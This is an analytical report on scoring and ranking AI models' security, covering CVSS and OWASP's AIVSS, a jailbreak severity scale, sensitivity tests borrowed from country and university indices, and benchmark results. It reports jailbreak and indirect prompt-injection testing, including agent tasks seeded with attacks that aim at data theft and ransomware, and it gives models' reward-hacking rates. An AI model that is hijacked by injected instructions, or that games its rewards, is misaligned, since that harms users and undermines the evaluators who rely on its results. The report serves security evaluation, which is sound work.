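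Spring and colleagues argue that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification, that companies misuse the Base Score as a measure of risk, and that the score ignores context such as danger to human life. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, replies that the score measures severity rather than risk, and that users should also consider factors such as financial losses and the threat of injury. CVSS also has optional scores that adjust for a user's environment and for changes over time. FIRST's reply is a fair answer to the complaint about misuse, but it doesn't justify the formula.

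In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent and 80% found it useful. These views are compatible because a security team with thousands of flaws to fix may benefit from a rough ordering, even if it shouldn't take a half-point difference seriously.

### Severity scores for AI

OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), released in 2026, uses the formula

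AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*.

Here *C* is the flaw's CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors that could make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

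A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, in an agent whose factors add up to 5, scores 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9 (High) if a working exploit exists and there are no mitigations. Partial mitigations lower the score to 6.6, and strong ones, which multiply it by 0.67, lower it to 5.3. Both are Medium, so the rating depends heavily on how the evaluator judges the mitigations. OWASP says the framework's designers chose 0.67 by consensus, as a provisional value until real-world data are available.

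All ten factors have equal weight, so an agent's score rises as much for taking instructions in natural language as for acting in critical systems without human approval. This is hard to defend as a general rule.

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to the formula itself, which adds up the factors and so gives a change from no autonomy to partial autonomy the same weight as a change from partial to full.

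In December 2025 OWASP surveyed contributors about the severity of ten risks to agents. They ranked access control violations first, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals or instructions. The main list in the same document is also supposed to rank risks from most to least severe in the view of experts, but it puts goal manipulation last. Cascading failures are third on that list and near the bottom in the survey.

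The average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks are closely connected. It could also mean that the contributors disagreed and their answers canceled out. For example, if half of them rated one risk at the top of the scale and another at the bottom, and the other half did the reverse, both risks would get the same average.

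Expert priorities also change as people use AI differently. In September, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of a separate list, the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency (giving a model more freedom to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third, according to Constantin's *The hardest AI security problems* (2026). Weights from an expert panel probably need regular updating too.

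Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modeled on CVSS and drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An evaluator scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, except that a jailbreak offering no new capability is always level 0.

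Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak that gives experts a very dangerous capability can get a lower total for being narrow, difficult to use and secret. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting evaluators raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

They can still argue about the original scores. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they find. Anthropic's draft includes scored examples but no test of whether independent evaluators would agree. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026).

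Using severity level numbers as weights in an aggregate rating understates how serious the higher levels are. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a level 4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak, and if it means ten, it is 1,000 times as serious. Averaging the level numbers would treat it as only four times as serious.

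### Disagreements that data could settle

Two experts can choose the same weights for different reasons. Suppose the first attack type in the earlier expected-harm example is jailbreaks and the second is injection. The company's figures then give jailbreaks one third of the weight and injection two thirds.

One expert expects 125 injection attempts instead of 500, which raises the weight on jailbreaks from one third to two thirds. Another accepts all the company's figures but thinks harm to outsiders should count four times as much as harm to the company and its users. If all the damage from jailbreaks falls on outsiders and none of the damage from injection does, this expert also gives jailbreaks two thirds. A year of server logs could show that the first expert's estimate is wrong, but it couldn't settle how much harm to outsiders should count.

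Records of attempts, incident reports and insurance claims could settle many factual disputes about common attacks. They will help much less with rare disasters, because there may be no past cases to estimate the damage from. Some answers also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021 this would have been a serious new capability, but today it would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

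Many of the CVSS disagreements were about definitions rather than facts or values. Two evaluators could agree that a malicious PDF arrives by email and still disagree about whether that makes it a network attack. Clearer definitions would help, and asking the same people again later would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

A survey can separate experts' disagreements about facts from questions of value that data can't settle, such as whether a stranger's safety matters more than a customer's privacy, or how much extra a company should pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. It could first ask each expert to estimate the number of attacks and the damage per successful attack, then give everyone the same figures and ask them to choose between models. Better data might help where the estimates differ. Once everyone is using the same figures, any differences in their choices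 beyond noise would mostly reflect values. A publisher could then offer a separate set of weights for each major view instead of averaging them into one that nobody holds.

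## Tests of ranking stability in country, university and machine-learning rankings

If several sets of weights are defensible, a publisher can compute the ranking under each and see which positions change. Statisticians have been testing published country and university rankings this way for two decades, usually varying the formula and the list of components along with the weights. The strongest countries and universities mostly stay near the top whatever the method, but those in the middle can move many places.

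### The procedure

*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed the approach that most later tests follow. The OECD handbook applies it to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents and schooling, for 23 countries.

The analyst first lists every choice that a reasonable person could make differently, along with the options for each.

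| Choice | Options for the Technology Achievement Index |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | Min-max, z-scores or none |
| Components | All eight, or any seven of them |
| Formula | Weighted average, geometric mean or pairwise voting |
| Source of the weights | Budget allocation, AHP or "benefit of the doubt" |
| Expert | Any one of 20 |

(Benefit of the doubt gives each country whatever weights make its own score as high as possible, provided that no country would score above 1 with those weights.)

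A computer then picks one option from each row at random, recomputes the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. It skips combinations that don't work together, such as a geometric mean with z-scores, because some z-scores are negative. Each country ends up with a list of ranks, and its rank interval runs from the best to the worst. The OECD instead plots the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out rare extremes. To summarize in one number how much the whole table moves, the analyst can average how many places each country moves from its published rank.

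The last step is to find out which choice causes the movement. Let *Y* be the result of interest, such as one country's rank, let *X*ᵢ be one of the choices, and let *X*₋ᵢ be all the other choices together. The first-order effect of choice *i* is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*),

and its total effect is

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

To measure the first-order effect, the analyst fixes choice *i* at each option in turn, averages *Y* over all the other choices, and measures how much the averages differ. This is the correlation ratio used earlier to measure a component's influence, applied here to a choice of method. To measure the total effect, the analyst fixes every choice except *i* and measures how much *Y* still varies. If the choices are independent, the total effect minus the first-order effect is the variation in *Y* that choice *i* causes only in combination with other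 choices.

The report's first example can be worked by hand. Model A resisted 98% of jailbreaks and 70% of injections, and Model B resisted 90% of jailbreaks and 84% of injections. Suppose the publisher is unsure whether to give jailbreaks 50% or 80% of the weight, and whether to score each model by its average or by its worst attack type. The table gives Model B's rank in each case.

| Weight on jailbreaks | Weighted average | Worst attack type |
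|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 |

The four ranks have a variance of 3/16. Model B's average rank is 1 in the first row and 1.5 in the second. These averages have a variance of 1/16, which divided by 3/16 gives the weight a first-order effect of 1/3. Changing the weight moves Model B between first and second under the average, a variance of 1/4, but doesn't change its rank under the worst-type rule, a variance of 0. The mean of these two variances is 1/8, which divided by 3/16 gives the weight a total effect of 2/3. The formula has the same two effects by symmetry.

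An analyst who started with equal weights and the average, then switched only the formula, to the worst-type rule, would conclude that the formula makes no difference, but it does at the other weight. This is the main reason to vary all the choices together.

If the publisher can settle only one choice, settling the one with the largest first-order effect should reduce the movement most. If a choice has a total effect of zero, the publisher can fix it at any option. The standard method needs *n*(*k* + 2) recomputations for *k* choices, with *n* in the hundreds or thousands. For a leaderboard with six choices and *n* = 1,000, that is 8,000 rankings, which an ordinary laptop can compute quickly.

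The share of runs in which a model comes first depends on which options the analyst listed and how often the computer picks each one, so coming first in 80% of runs doesn't mean a model has an 80% chance of being the safest. Listing two more kinds of average would raise the share of runs that compare Model A and Model B by an average, without any change in the models.

### Results for the Technology Achievement Index

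With all five choices varying, the average country moved almost three places from its published rank. In some runs that used pairwise voting, the average shift reached nine places. Countries at the top and bottom moved little, and those in the middle moved most. The OECD concluded that if the listed choices reflect how much experts disagree, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

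The OECD then repeated the test with the weighted average as the only formula and added a choice between two ways of filling in missing data. The table shows the effects on the average shift in rank.

| Choice | First-order, formula varies | Total, formula varies | First-order, formula fixed | Total, formula fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.245 | 0.425 | | |
| Dropping a component | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
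| Source of the weights | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Rescaling | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | | | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first test, the formula had the largest effect by itself, but the separate effects of each choice added up to only about half of the variance. The rest came from combinations of choices. The Netherlands, for example, did well under a geometric mean with budget-allocation weights and badly under pairwise voting with AHP weights. For the United Kingdom, combinations accounted for 73% of the variance in rank, so a test that changed one choice at a time could have missed most of it. Some of this interaction is built into the design, because the choice of expert has no effect when the weights come from the benefit-of-the-doubt method.

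With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth under the weighted average, ninth under pairwise voting and 16th under the geometric mean. It had over four times as many patents as Finland relative to its population, but less than a tenth of Finland's royalties and about a fortieth of its internet figure. The formula mattered because a weighted average lets the high patent figure make up for the two low ones, while a geometric mean mostly doesn't.

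Fixing the formula made the ranking look much more stable. (The second test covered 72 countries rather than 23, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.) The OECD therefore recommends that developers agree on a formula before they start, which is good advice if they really do agree. But if a publisher simply prefers weighted averages, tests a range of weights and calls the ranking robust, that result is partly due to leaving out the choice that had the largest effect in the first test.

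Rescaling hardly mattered, even though a third model could reverse the order of two others under min-max or z-scores. One reason is that pairwise voting ignores rescaling. Another is that min-max and z-scores tend to give similar results, because components with a wide range usually have a large standard deviation too. The test didn't include a transformation like log-odds. The result suggests that the choice between min-max and z-scores matters little, but it provides little evidence about whether a security rating should use either of them instead of raw rates.

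The result for missing data has a similar limit. Malaysia's rank was insensitive to the choice between two estimation methods, even though one of them gave it 234 patents per million people, which the OECD calls unrealistic. But this was only one of eight numbers, while a rater who has eight of the 16 results for a model would have to estimate the other half.

### University rankings

University rankings did worse on the same test. In *Higher Education Rankings*, Saisana and D'Hombres (2008) pooled the six indicators from the Shanghai ranking with the six from the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES) ranking. They used all 12 to rank the 88 universities in both the Shanghai top 100 and the THES top 200, under 130 scenarios with different indicators, weights and formulas.

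Harvard came in the top five in every scenario, and the University of Pennsylvania was always between 11th and 15th. For about 50 of the 88 universities, the ranks varied so much that Saisana and D'Hombres could not estimate a meaningful rank. Washington University in St. Louis appeared in ten different bands of ranks, nearly all five places wide, and no band contained it in more than 16% of scenarios. Saisana and D'Hombres also compared their results with the published tables, and judged that the publishers' choices had biased the THES ranks of 26 universities and the Shanghai ranks of 33.

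They recommend publishing a range of ranks for each university. Ranges would have stopped readers from concluding, for example, that Paris VI was better or worse than McGill, when the data supported neither conclusion.

In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) found that conclusions drawn from the rankings about single universities and countries were unsound, but that conclusions about large regions, based on how many top institutions each region has, were more robust. Regional results are plausibly more stable because a region's count doesn't change when two of its own universities swap places. Security ratings could similarly group models into tiers, provided that the boundaries fall in real gaps between models.

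One recommendation in the 2008 study seems more doubtful. Saisana and D'Hombres suggest revising the set of indicators until most universities have a narrow range of ranks. Narrow ranges are desirable, but an easy way to get them is to drop the indicators whose results differ from the rest, which makes the ranking worse. For example, a security publisher could remove indirect injection from a rating that otherwise consists of jailbreak tests. The ranking would become more stable, but it would no longer measure the risk that matters most to someone running an email assistant.

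### Stated weights compared with actual influence

Recomputing ranks requires a list of alternative methods, but Paruolo and colleagues used the correlation ratio to examine six indices without changing them. They divided each component's weight and correlation ratio by those of the most heavily weighted component, then recorded the largest difference between the two results for any component. If that difference were zero, every component would have the relative influence its weight suggests.

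| Index | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking | 0.36 |
| THES university ranking | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 |

In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the largest weight, 2/7 each. Holding "sustainable use of resources" constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in countries' scores, while holding "sustainable world" constant would have removed less than a tenth. This happened because countries that did well on some components tended to do badly on others. To make these two components equally influential, and twice as influential as the others, the publisher would have had to give "sustainable use of resources" 16% of the weight and "sustainable world" 41%.

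The THES ranking gave 20% of its weight to the ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching. When Paruolo and colleagues scaled the influence of all six indicators to total 100%, the ratio's share was 9%. The comparison between the two university rankings is less certain than it looks in the table, because the discrepancy depends on how smooth a curve the analyst fits. Across the settings the researchers tried, the discrepancy ranged from 0.26 to 0.50 for the Shanghai ranking and from 0.29 to 0.55 for THES.

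In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income but almost the same influence. All four indicators were strongly correlated, so each would have put the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Rankings like this pass any test that varies the weights. If resistance to different attacks were as strongly correlated across AI models, the weights would matter little, and there would be little need for more than one type of test.

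### The Human Development Index's change of formula

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme changed the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of its health, education and income components, so that a high score on one would compensate less for a low score on another. Paruolo and colleagues recomputed the new index with an arithmetic mean and found that the three components were about equally influential under either formula.

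It made a large difference to the trade-offs. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that the new formula put an extremely low value on longer lives in poor countries. The calculation is short. The 2010 index measured life expectancy from a minimum of 20 years, and income on a logarithmic scale from a minimum of $163 per person. If life expectancy falls by a year, the income that keeps the geometric mean the same is approximately

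income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20).

In the Human Development Index, an extra year of life expectancy is implicitly worth about $6 per person per year in a country with an income of $300 and a life expectancy of 50, and about $3,700 in one with an income of $40,000 and a life expectancy of 80. Ravallion's own figures ranged from about 50 cents in Zimbabwe to nearly $9,000 in the richest countries. A very poor country could therefore let its health system decay and still improve its score with a little economic growth. He argued that a different formula could have limited substitution between components without producing these values.

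Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who had worked on the 2010 Human Development Report, replied in *The HDI 2010* (2011) that the index measures people's capabilities, not welfare, so its trade-offs should not be read as prices on human life. This reasonably answers the charge that the UN values a year of life in Zimbabwe at 50 cents. It doesn't do much to answer the practical complaint, because a government that wants a better score faces the same trade-off whatever the index is supposed to measure.

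A security rating that uses a geometric mean could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model resists 2% of attacks of one type and 80% of another. With equal weights, raising the first rate to 3% would offset a fall in the second to about 53%. The publisher chose the geometric mean to stop developers from neglecting a weakness, but the developer could now let through about 27 more of every 100 attacks of the second type in exchange for an improvement that hardly any attacker would notice. A test based on ranks or influence could easily miss this, so a publisher should also calculate a few trade-offs for real models and check that they look sensible.

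### Testing one pair at a time

A buyer choosing between two models doesn't need their full rank intervals, which can be misleading. If Model X ranks first and Model Y second under one method, and X ranks third and Y fourth under another, their intervals overlap even though X is ahead both times.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth's test deals with pairs directly. It starts from the published weights and asks how far they can move in any direction before the order changes. Let *G* be Model X's lead over Model Y at the published weights, and let *B* be the largest lead that Y has over X on any single attack type. The test allows every set of weights of the form

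(1 − *r*) × published weights + *r* × any weights at all,

where *r* runs from 0 (only the published weights) to 1 (no restriction). The worst case for X is that the free part all goes to the attack type on which Y leads by *B*. X's lead is then (1 − *r*)*G* − *rB*, so X stays at least level for all the allowed weights as long as

*r* ≤ *G* / (*G* + *B*).

In the report's first example, Model B led by 3 points at equal weights and trailed by 8 on jailbreaks, so it stays ahead up to *r* = 3/11, or 27%. This corresponds to jailbreak weights from 36% to 64%, and the upper end is the crossover weight. The two models in the example about formulas were half a point apart, and the one behind led by 18 points on one attack type, so the overall lead holds only up to *r* = 0.5/18.5, or 3%. If X dominates Y, Y leads on no attack type, so *r* can reach 100% without Y overtaking X.

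This is probably the easiest useful thing a publisher could add to a leaderboard. It takes one line of arithmetic per pair, requires no simulation, and gives readers a number they can compare across pairs. But it covers only the weights, and only for a weighted average. It also treats every direction of change in the weights as equally plausible, so a pair can get a low number because of a set of weights nobody would propose.

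Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, use a probabilistic alternative based on pairwise comparisons of indicators by experts in universities, industry and government. Their rank acceptability index is the share of sampled parameter sets that put a country at a given rank, and their pairwise winning index is the share that put one country ahead of another. For the imaginary Models X and Y above, the pairwise winning index would be 100%, meaning that one model ranks ahead of the other under every sampled parameter set, which a buyer couldn't see from the overlapping intervals. This method improves on the *r* test by excluding sets of weights inconsistent with the experts' answers, but someone has to collect those answers.

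### The four-step compensability check

Most tests of this kind vary the formula without accounting for how much each version lets good results make up for bad ones. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues propose a four-step check for anyone building an index.

1. State whether the formula is fully, partially or non-compensatory.
2. Rank everything with the chosen formula and with generalised means at a range of exponents, from the arithmetic mean down to the minimum, using the same weights. Report which exponent gives the most similar ranking, how well the chosen ranking correlates with a baseline that uses the same weights, and how many entries move and how far.
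3. Score a balanced and a lopsided profile that have the same arithmetic mean, and report what share of the score the lopsided one keeps.
4. Report each entry's range of ranks over all the defensible alternatives.

If the ranges are narrow and the correlations high, the publisher can use the simplest transparent formula. If the ranges are wide, the publisher should report them or the groups, explain its choice of formula, and show the separate results.

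They applied the check to 17 methods, using their made-up data for ten countries. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 with the arithmetic mean. The two methods that take their weights from the data differed most from it, with correlations of about 0.55. Principal component analysis, which gives weight to whatever varies most, gave negative weights to the environmental indicators. The country it ranked first was the worst of the ten on both of them. Benefit of the doubt gave a perfect score to a country that was worst on all three social indicators. Without these two methods, the first country's interval narrows from 1–10 to 6–10.

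The second step is helpful because a formula's name doesn't reliably indicate what ranking it will produce. Pairwise voting, for example, is non-compensatory by definition, but its ranking was closer to the arithmetic mean's than to the minimum's.

The result of the third step depends on where the scale starts. With the same formula, one of the tested methods gives the lopsided profile 62% of the balanced profile's score when the scale starts at zero and 90% when it starts at 70. Resistance rates have a natural zero, so a security publisher can avoid this problem by using the rates directly.

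The decision rule can miss changes that matter to buyers. If the top two of ten models swap places and the rest stay where they are, the rank correlation is still 0.99. A buyer who picks the top model would get a different product, but the publisher would conclude that the formula hardly matters. A security publisher should therefore report how often the top-ranked model changes, as well as the correlation.

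### Machine-learning benchmarks

Researchers who compare AI systems on many tasks have the same problem, and their work is closer to security ratings because both rank models.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, showed that the choice of tasks alone can change which method looks best. They recomputed rankings on subsets of the tasks in well-known language and vision benchmarks, and the order of the models changed substantially. There are 24,310 ways to pick eight benchmarks from a collection of 17, the size of Gray Swan's tracker in early December. Someone who wanted a particular model to win could search these sets for one that favours it, and even someone choosing in good faith would partly determine the winner by accident.

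Other researchers have proposed combining benchmark scores by voting instead of averaging. In *What are the best Systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) treated each task as a voter that ranks the systems. They looked for the ranking that agrees best with all the tasks, using Borda's points as a fast approximation. On more than 270,000 real and synthetic scores, this method led to different conclusions about the best systems than averaging did, and they found it more reliable. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2023) proposed a set of voting rules, found them more robust than averaging, and showed that they can handle missing scores.

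Voting can be more robust than averaging when a score is wrong. Suppose a tester mistakenly records a resistance rate of 7% instead of 70% for one of ten attack types. The model's average falls by 6.3 points, which could drop it many places, but in a pairwise vote it can lose at most one vote out of ten against each rival. The vote would change just as little if the 7% were correct, which may be acceptable in a benchmark of general ability but not in a security rating.

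In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) were less optimistic about voting. They measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models (its diversity) and how sensitive the benchmark is to changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weaker models to a benchmark that combines ranks. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive.

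This doesn't contradict the two papers in favor of voting, because they tested different disturbances. Voting is less sensitive than averaging raw scores to odd scores and mismatched scales, but more sensitive to changes in the list of competitors.

The trade-off is nearly unavoidable, because weights matter only when tasks rank the models differently. A very stable benchmark may therefore be one whose tasks all measure the same thing. Revising university indicators until the ranks stop changing raises the same problem.

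When a security rating averages raw scores, adding useless attacks to one test has the same effect as reducing that test's weight, and this could happen by accident. Suppose one model has attack success rates of 10% and 30% on two attack types and another has 20% and 22%. The first looks safer because its average is lower, 20% against 21%. The tester then doubles the number of attacks of the first type by adding old ones that no longer work on either model. The rates for that type halve, to 5% and 10%, and the averages become 17.5% and 16%. The second model now looks safer, although neither model has changed and the first is still better on the same attack type.

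Whether this change is irrelevant depends on what the rates are for. If the score estimates expected harm and real attackers use those old attacks half the time, the lower rates are correct, as long as the harm formula includes the old attacks in its number of attempts. If the tester added the old attacks because they were easy to find, the change in the ranking is an accident of that choice.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested rankings based on people's votes on pairs of responses. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order at the top. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, removing a tiny fraction was enough. A ranking based on expert judgments of responses to carefully written questions was more stable. Searching for the most damaging votes to remove is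 a harsher test than random sampling, but it is relevant wherever somebody might try to manipulate a leaderboard.

### Adapting the tests to security ratings

A security publisher can take over the procedure almost unchanged, but should not copy the list of alternatives.

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting scores each country using the weights that favor it most. This has a diplomatic justification, since each government can choose its own priorities and none can complain that the weights were unfair. The justification doesn't carry over to AI security, because a model's developer can't choose which attacks people will try. A model that resisted every jailbreak but no prompt injections would get a perfect score. If anyone should choose the weights, it is the attacker, who would put all the weight on the model's weakest category and so reduce its overall score to its score in that category.

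Dropping one component at a time is also a much harsher test when there are few components. Removing one of the Technology Achievement Index's eight indicators leaves most of the index intact, while removing one of the two rates in Cisco's leaderboard leaves a ranking by single-turn or multi-turn attacks alone. If those two rankings differ, that is important to know, but it isn't a sign that Cisco combined the rates badly. A fairer test for a small index would replace each component with another test of the same attack type, where one exists.

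For rescaling, the analyst can use raw rates as the baseline and log-odds as the main alternative.

It also helps to separate disagreement about weights from differences in use. If an analyst samples every weight between those that suit a public chatbot and those that suit an email assistant, any two models with different strengths will get wide intervals. The ranking would then look unreliable, when there may be two quite reliable rankings, one for each kind of buyer. It is better to run the test once for each use, with a range of weights that people with that use in mind might choose.

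The studies of country and university rankings mostly took the measured data as given and varied only how the publisher processed it. This may be acceptable for countries, because a statistical office that counts patents again should get a similar number. But an attack success rate can change a great deal when a different team writes the attacks. A rank interval that comes only from varying the weights and the formula omits this variation, so it is the narrowest interval a security publisher could honestly report.

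## Measured results for the same models under different attacks

Changing the weights can't reorder two models if one scores higher on every test, so how much the weights matter depends on how often different models do better on different tests. In published results, model rankings are mostly similar across closely related tests, such as chemical and biological misuse, but often differ between misuse and indirect prompt injection. In an older set of 26 models, those that refused harmful requests most reliably also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

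### Chemical misuse, biological misuse and indirect injection

Three of the newest models in Gray Swan's tracker rank in the same order on each of these tests. Lower figures are safer on every test, and the misuse figures are for a single attempt.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
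| Reward hacking | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Astra does at least as well as Sol on every attack, and Sol does at least as well as Neon, so changing the weights can't reorder them. The gaps between Astra and Sol are small enough that noise might account for some of them. For comparison, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

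Unsurprisingly, the two misuse tests give similar results. Both measure whether jailbreaks can get a model to help with weapons, and a developer that trains a model to refuse one kind of weapons request will probably train it to refuse the other. A rating that included both as separate components would nearly count the same strength twice.

The ranking seems to be different for indirect prompt injection. Faisal reports that the tracker's leaderboard "flips" on that test, with Google's newest Gemini models among the strongest. He gives no injection rates for Astra, Sol or Neon, so it is unclear whether Neon overtakes either of the others. If it does, their overall order depends on the weights. Neon's average on the two misuse tests is 3.8 points worse than Astra's, so a 3.8-point lead on injection would tie them if misuse and injection had equal weight. With a 10-point lead, Neon would rank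 ahead unless misuse had more than about 72% of the weight.

A lead that large is possible because the injection rates go much higher than the misuse rates in the table. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had an injection rate of 94.3%, which Faisal describes as "of 15 attempts". This presumably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3% of cases. The misuse rates are based on only one attempt, so averaging the two would give injection more influence than its stated weight suggests.

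Changing the rating's weights probably wouldn't help Nemotron. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra.

Google's models haven't always been strong against injection. In the agent-hijacking contest that Dziemian described, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer's next model may not have the same strengths as its last one.

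### Two leaderboards with five models in common

A larger comparison is possible between two leaderboards from different companies, one for indirect injection and one for misuse.

In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor inserted attacks into long professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' objectives include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. The headline attack success rate pools all test cases, so each objective's implicit weight is its share of those cases. A buyer who fears ransomware much more than data theft would need a separate success rate for each objective.

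The rates for 22 models run from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates and has a commercial reason to make agents look vulnerable, so the rates may be too high overall. This incentive doesn't obviously favor one developer over another.

Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) measures resistance to misuse. Human experts wrote its 500 single-turn adversarial prompts, which cover weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial activities. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains usable harmful content. Three language models answer the questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of yes answers. A response that gets a yes on half its questions counts as half a failure, so the risk score isn't quite an attack success rate.

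The experts developed the prompts by probing existing models, which can be unfair to those models. To limit this, they developed about a fifth of the prompts on each of four large developers' models and the rest on other developers' models. This helps make comparisons among early 2025 models fairer, but newer models may have an advantage because nobody developed the prompts against them.

Five current models appear on both leaderboards. Lower is safer on each.

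| | FORTRESS risk score | FrontierBreach attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15.6 ± 1.9 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.4 ± 2.0 | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.7 ± 1.8 | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 19.5 ± 2.2 | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.3 ± 1.9 | 30.5% ± 6.5 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. With only five models, two unrelated orders would agree at least this well about a third of the time. (The fifteen models that Conley and Chang tested with single-turn and multi-turn attacks allow a better test of a different pair of components.)

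Four of the ten model pairs change order between the leaderboards. In two of those pairs, Fable against Carbon and Kimi against Argon, the FORTRESS scores are within a point, so those reversals could easily be noise. The reversal between Fable and Argon is better supported. Fable is 3.9 points safer on FORTRESS and Argon is 5.7 points safer on FrontierBreach, and both gaps exceed the combined margins of error if the published margins are 95% intervals.

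Even that reversal isn't certain. Each of PromptArmor's rates matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which suggests 42 cases with five runs each. Repeated runs of one case tend to give similar results, so the real margins of error may be wider. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, while Scale AI lists Kimi at maximum effort.

The overall ranking can be stable across a wide range of weights even when the rank correlation is low. In a weighted average of these two columns, the order matches FrontierBreach's for any FORTRESS weight from zero to 59%. Fable then overtakes Argon, but Carbon stays first until FORTRESS has about 90% of the weight. The order is this stable because the five models' scores span 48 points on FrontierBreach and less than 6 on FORTRESS, so FrontierBreach determines most of the comparisons.

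Two tests of the same attack type can also produce very different results for the same model. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's own indirect-injection rates for its GPT-5.6 models as 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On FrontierBreach, Sol's rate is 33.3%, which ties it for 11th of the 22 models. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so both figures could be correct. But a publisher's choice of which figure to use for the injection component may affect Sol's position more than any reasonable choice of weight.

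Grok 4.5 does badly in every comparison that includes it. It ranks last on FrontierBreach and was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Harmful requests to agents

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much safer when the harmful request comes from the user. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, published its first safety results for agents on December 3, 2026. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the test. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each attempted every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, for about 55,000 runs in total. Other models judged whether the agent had helped.

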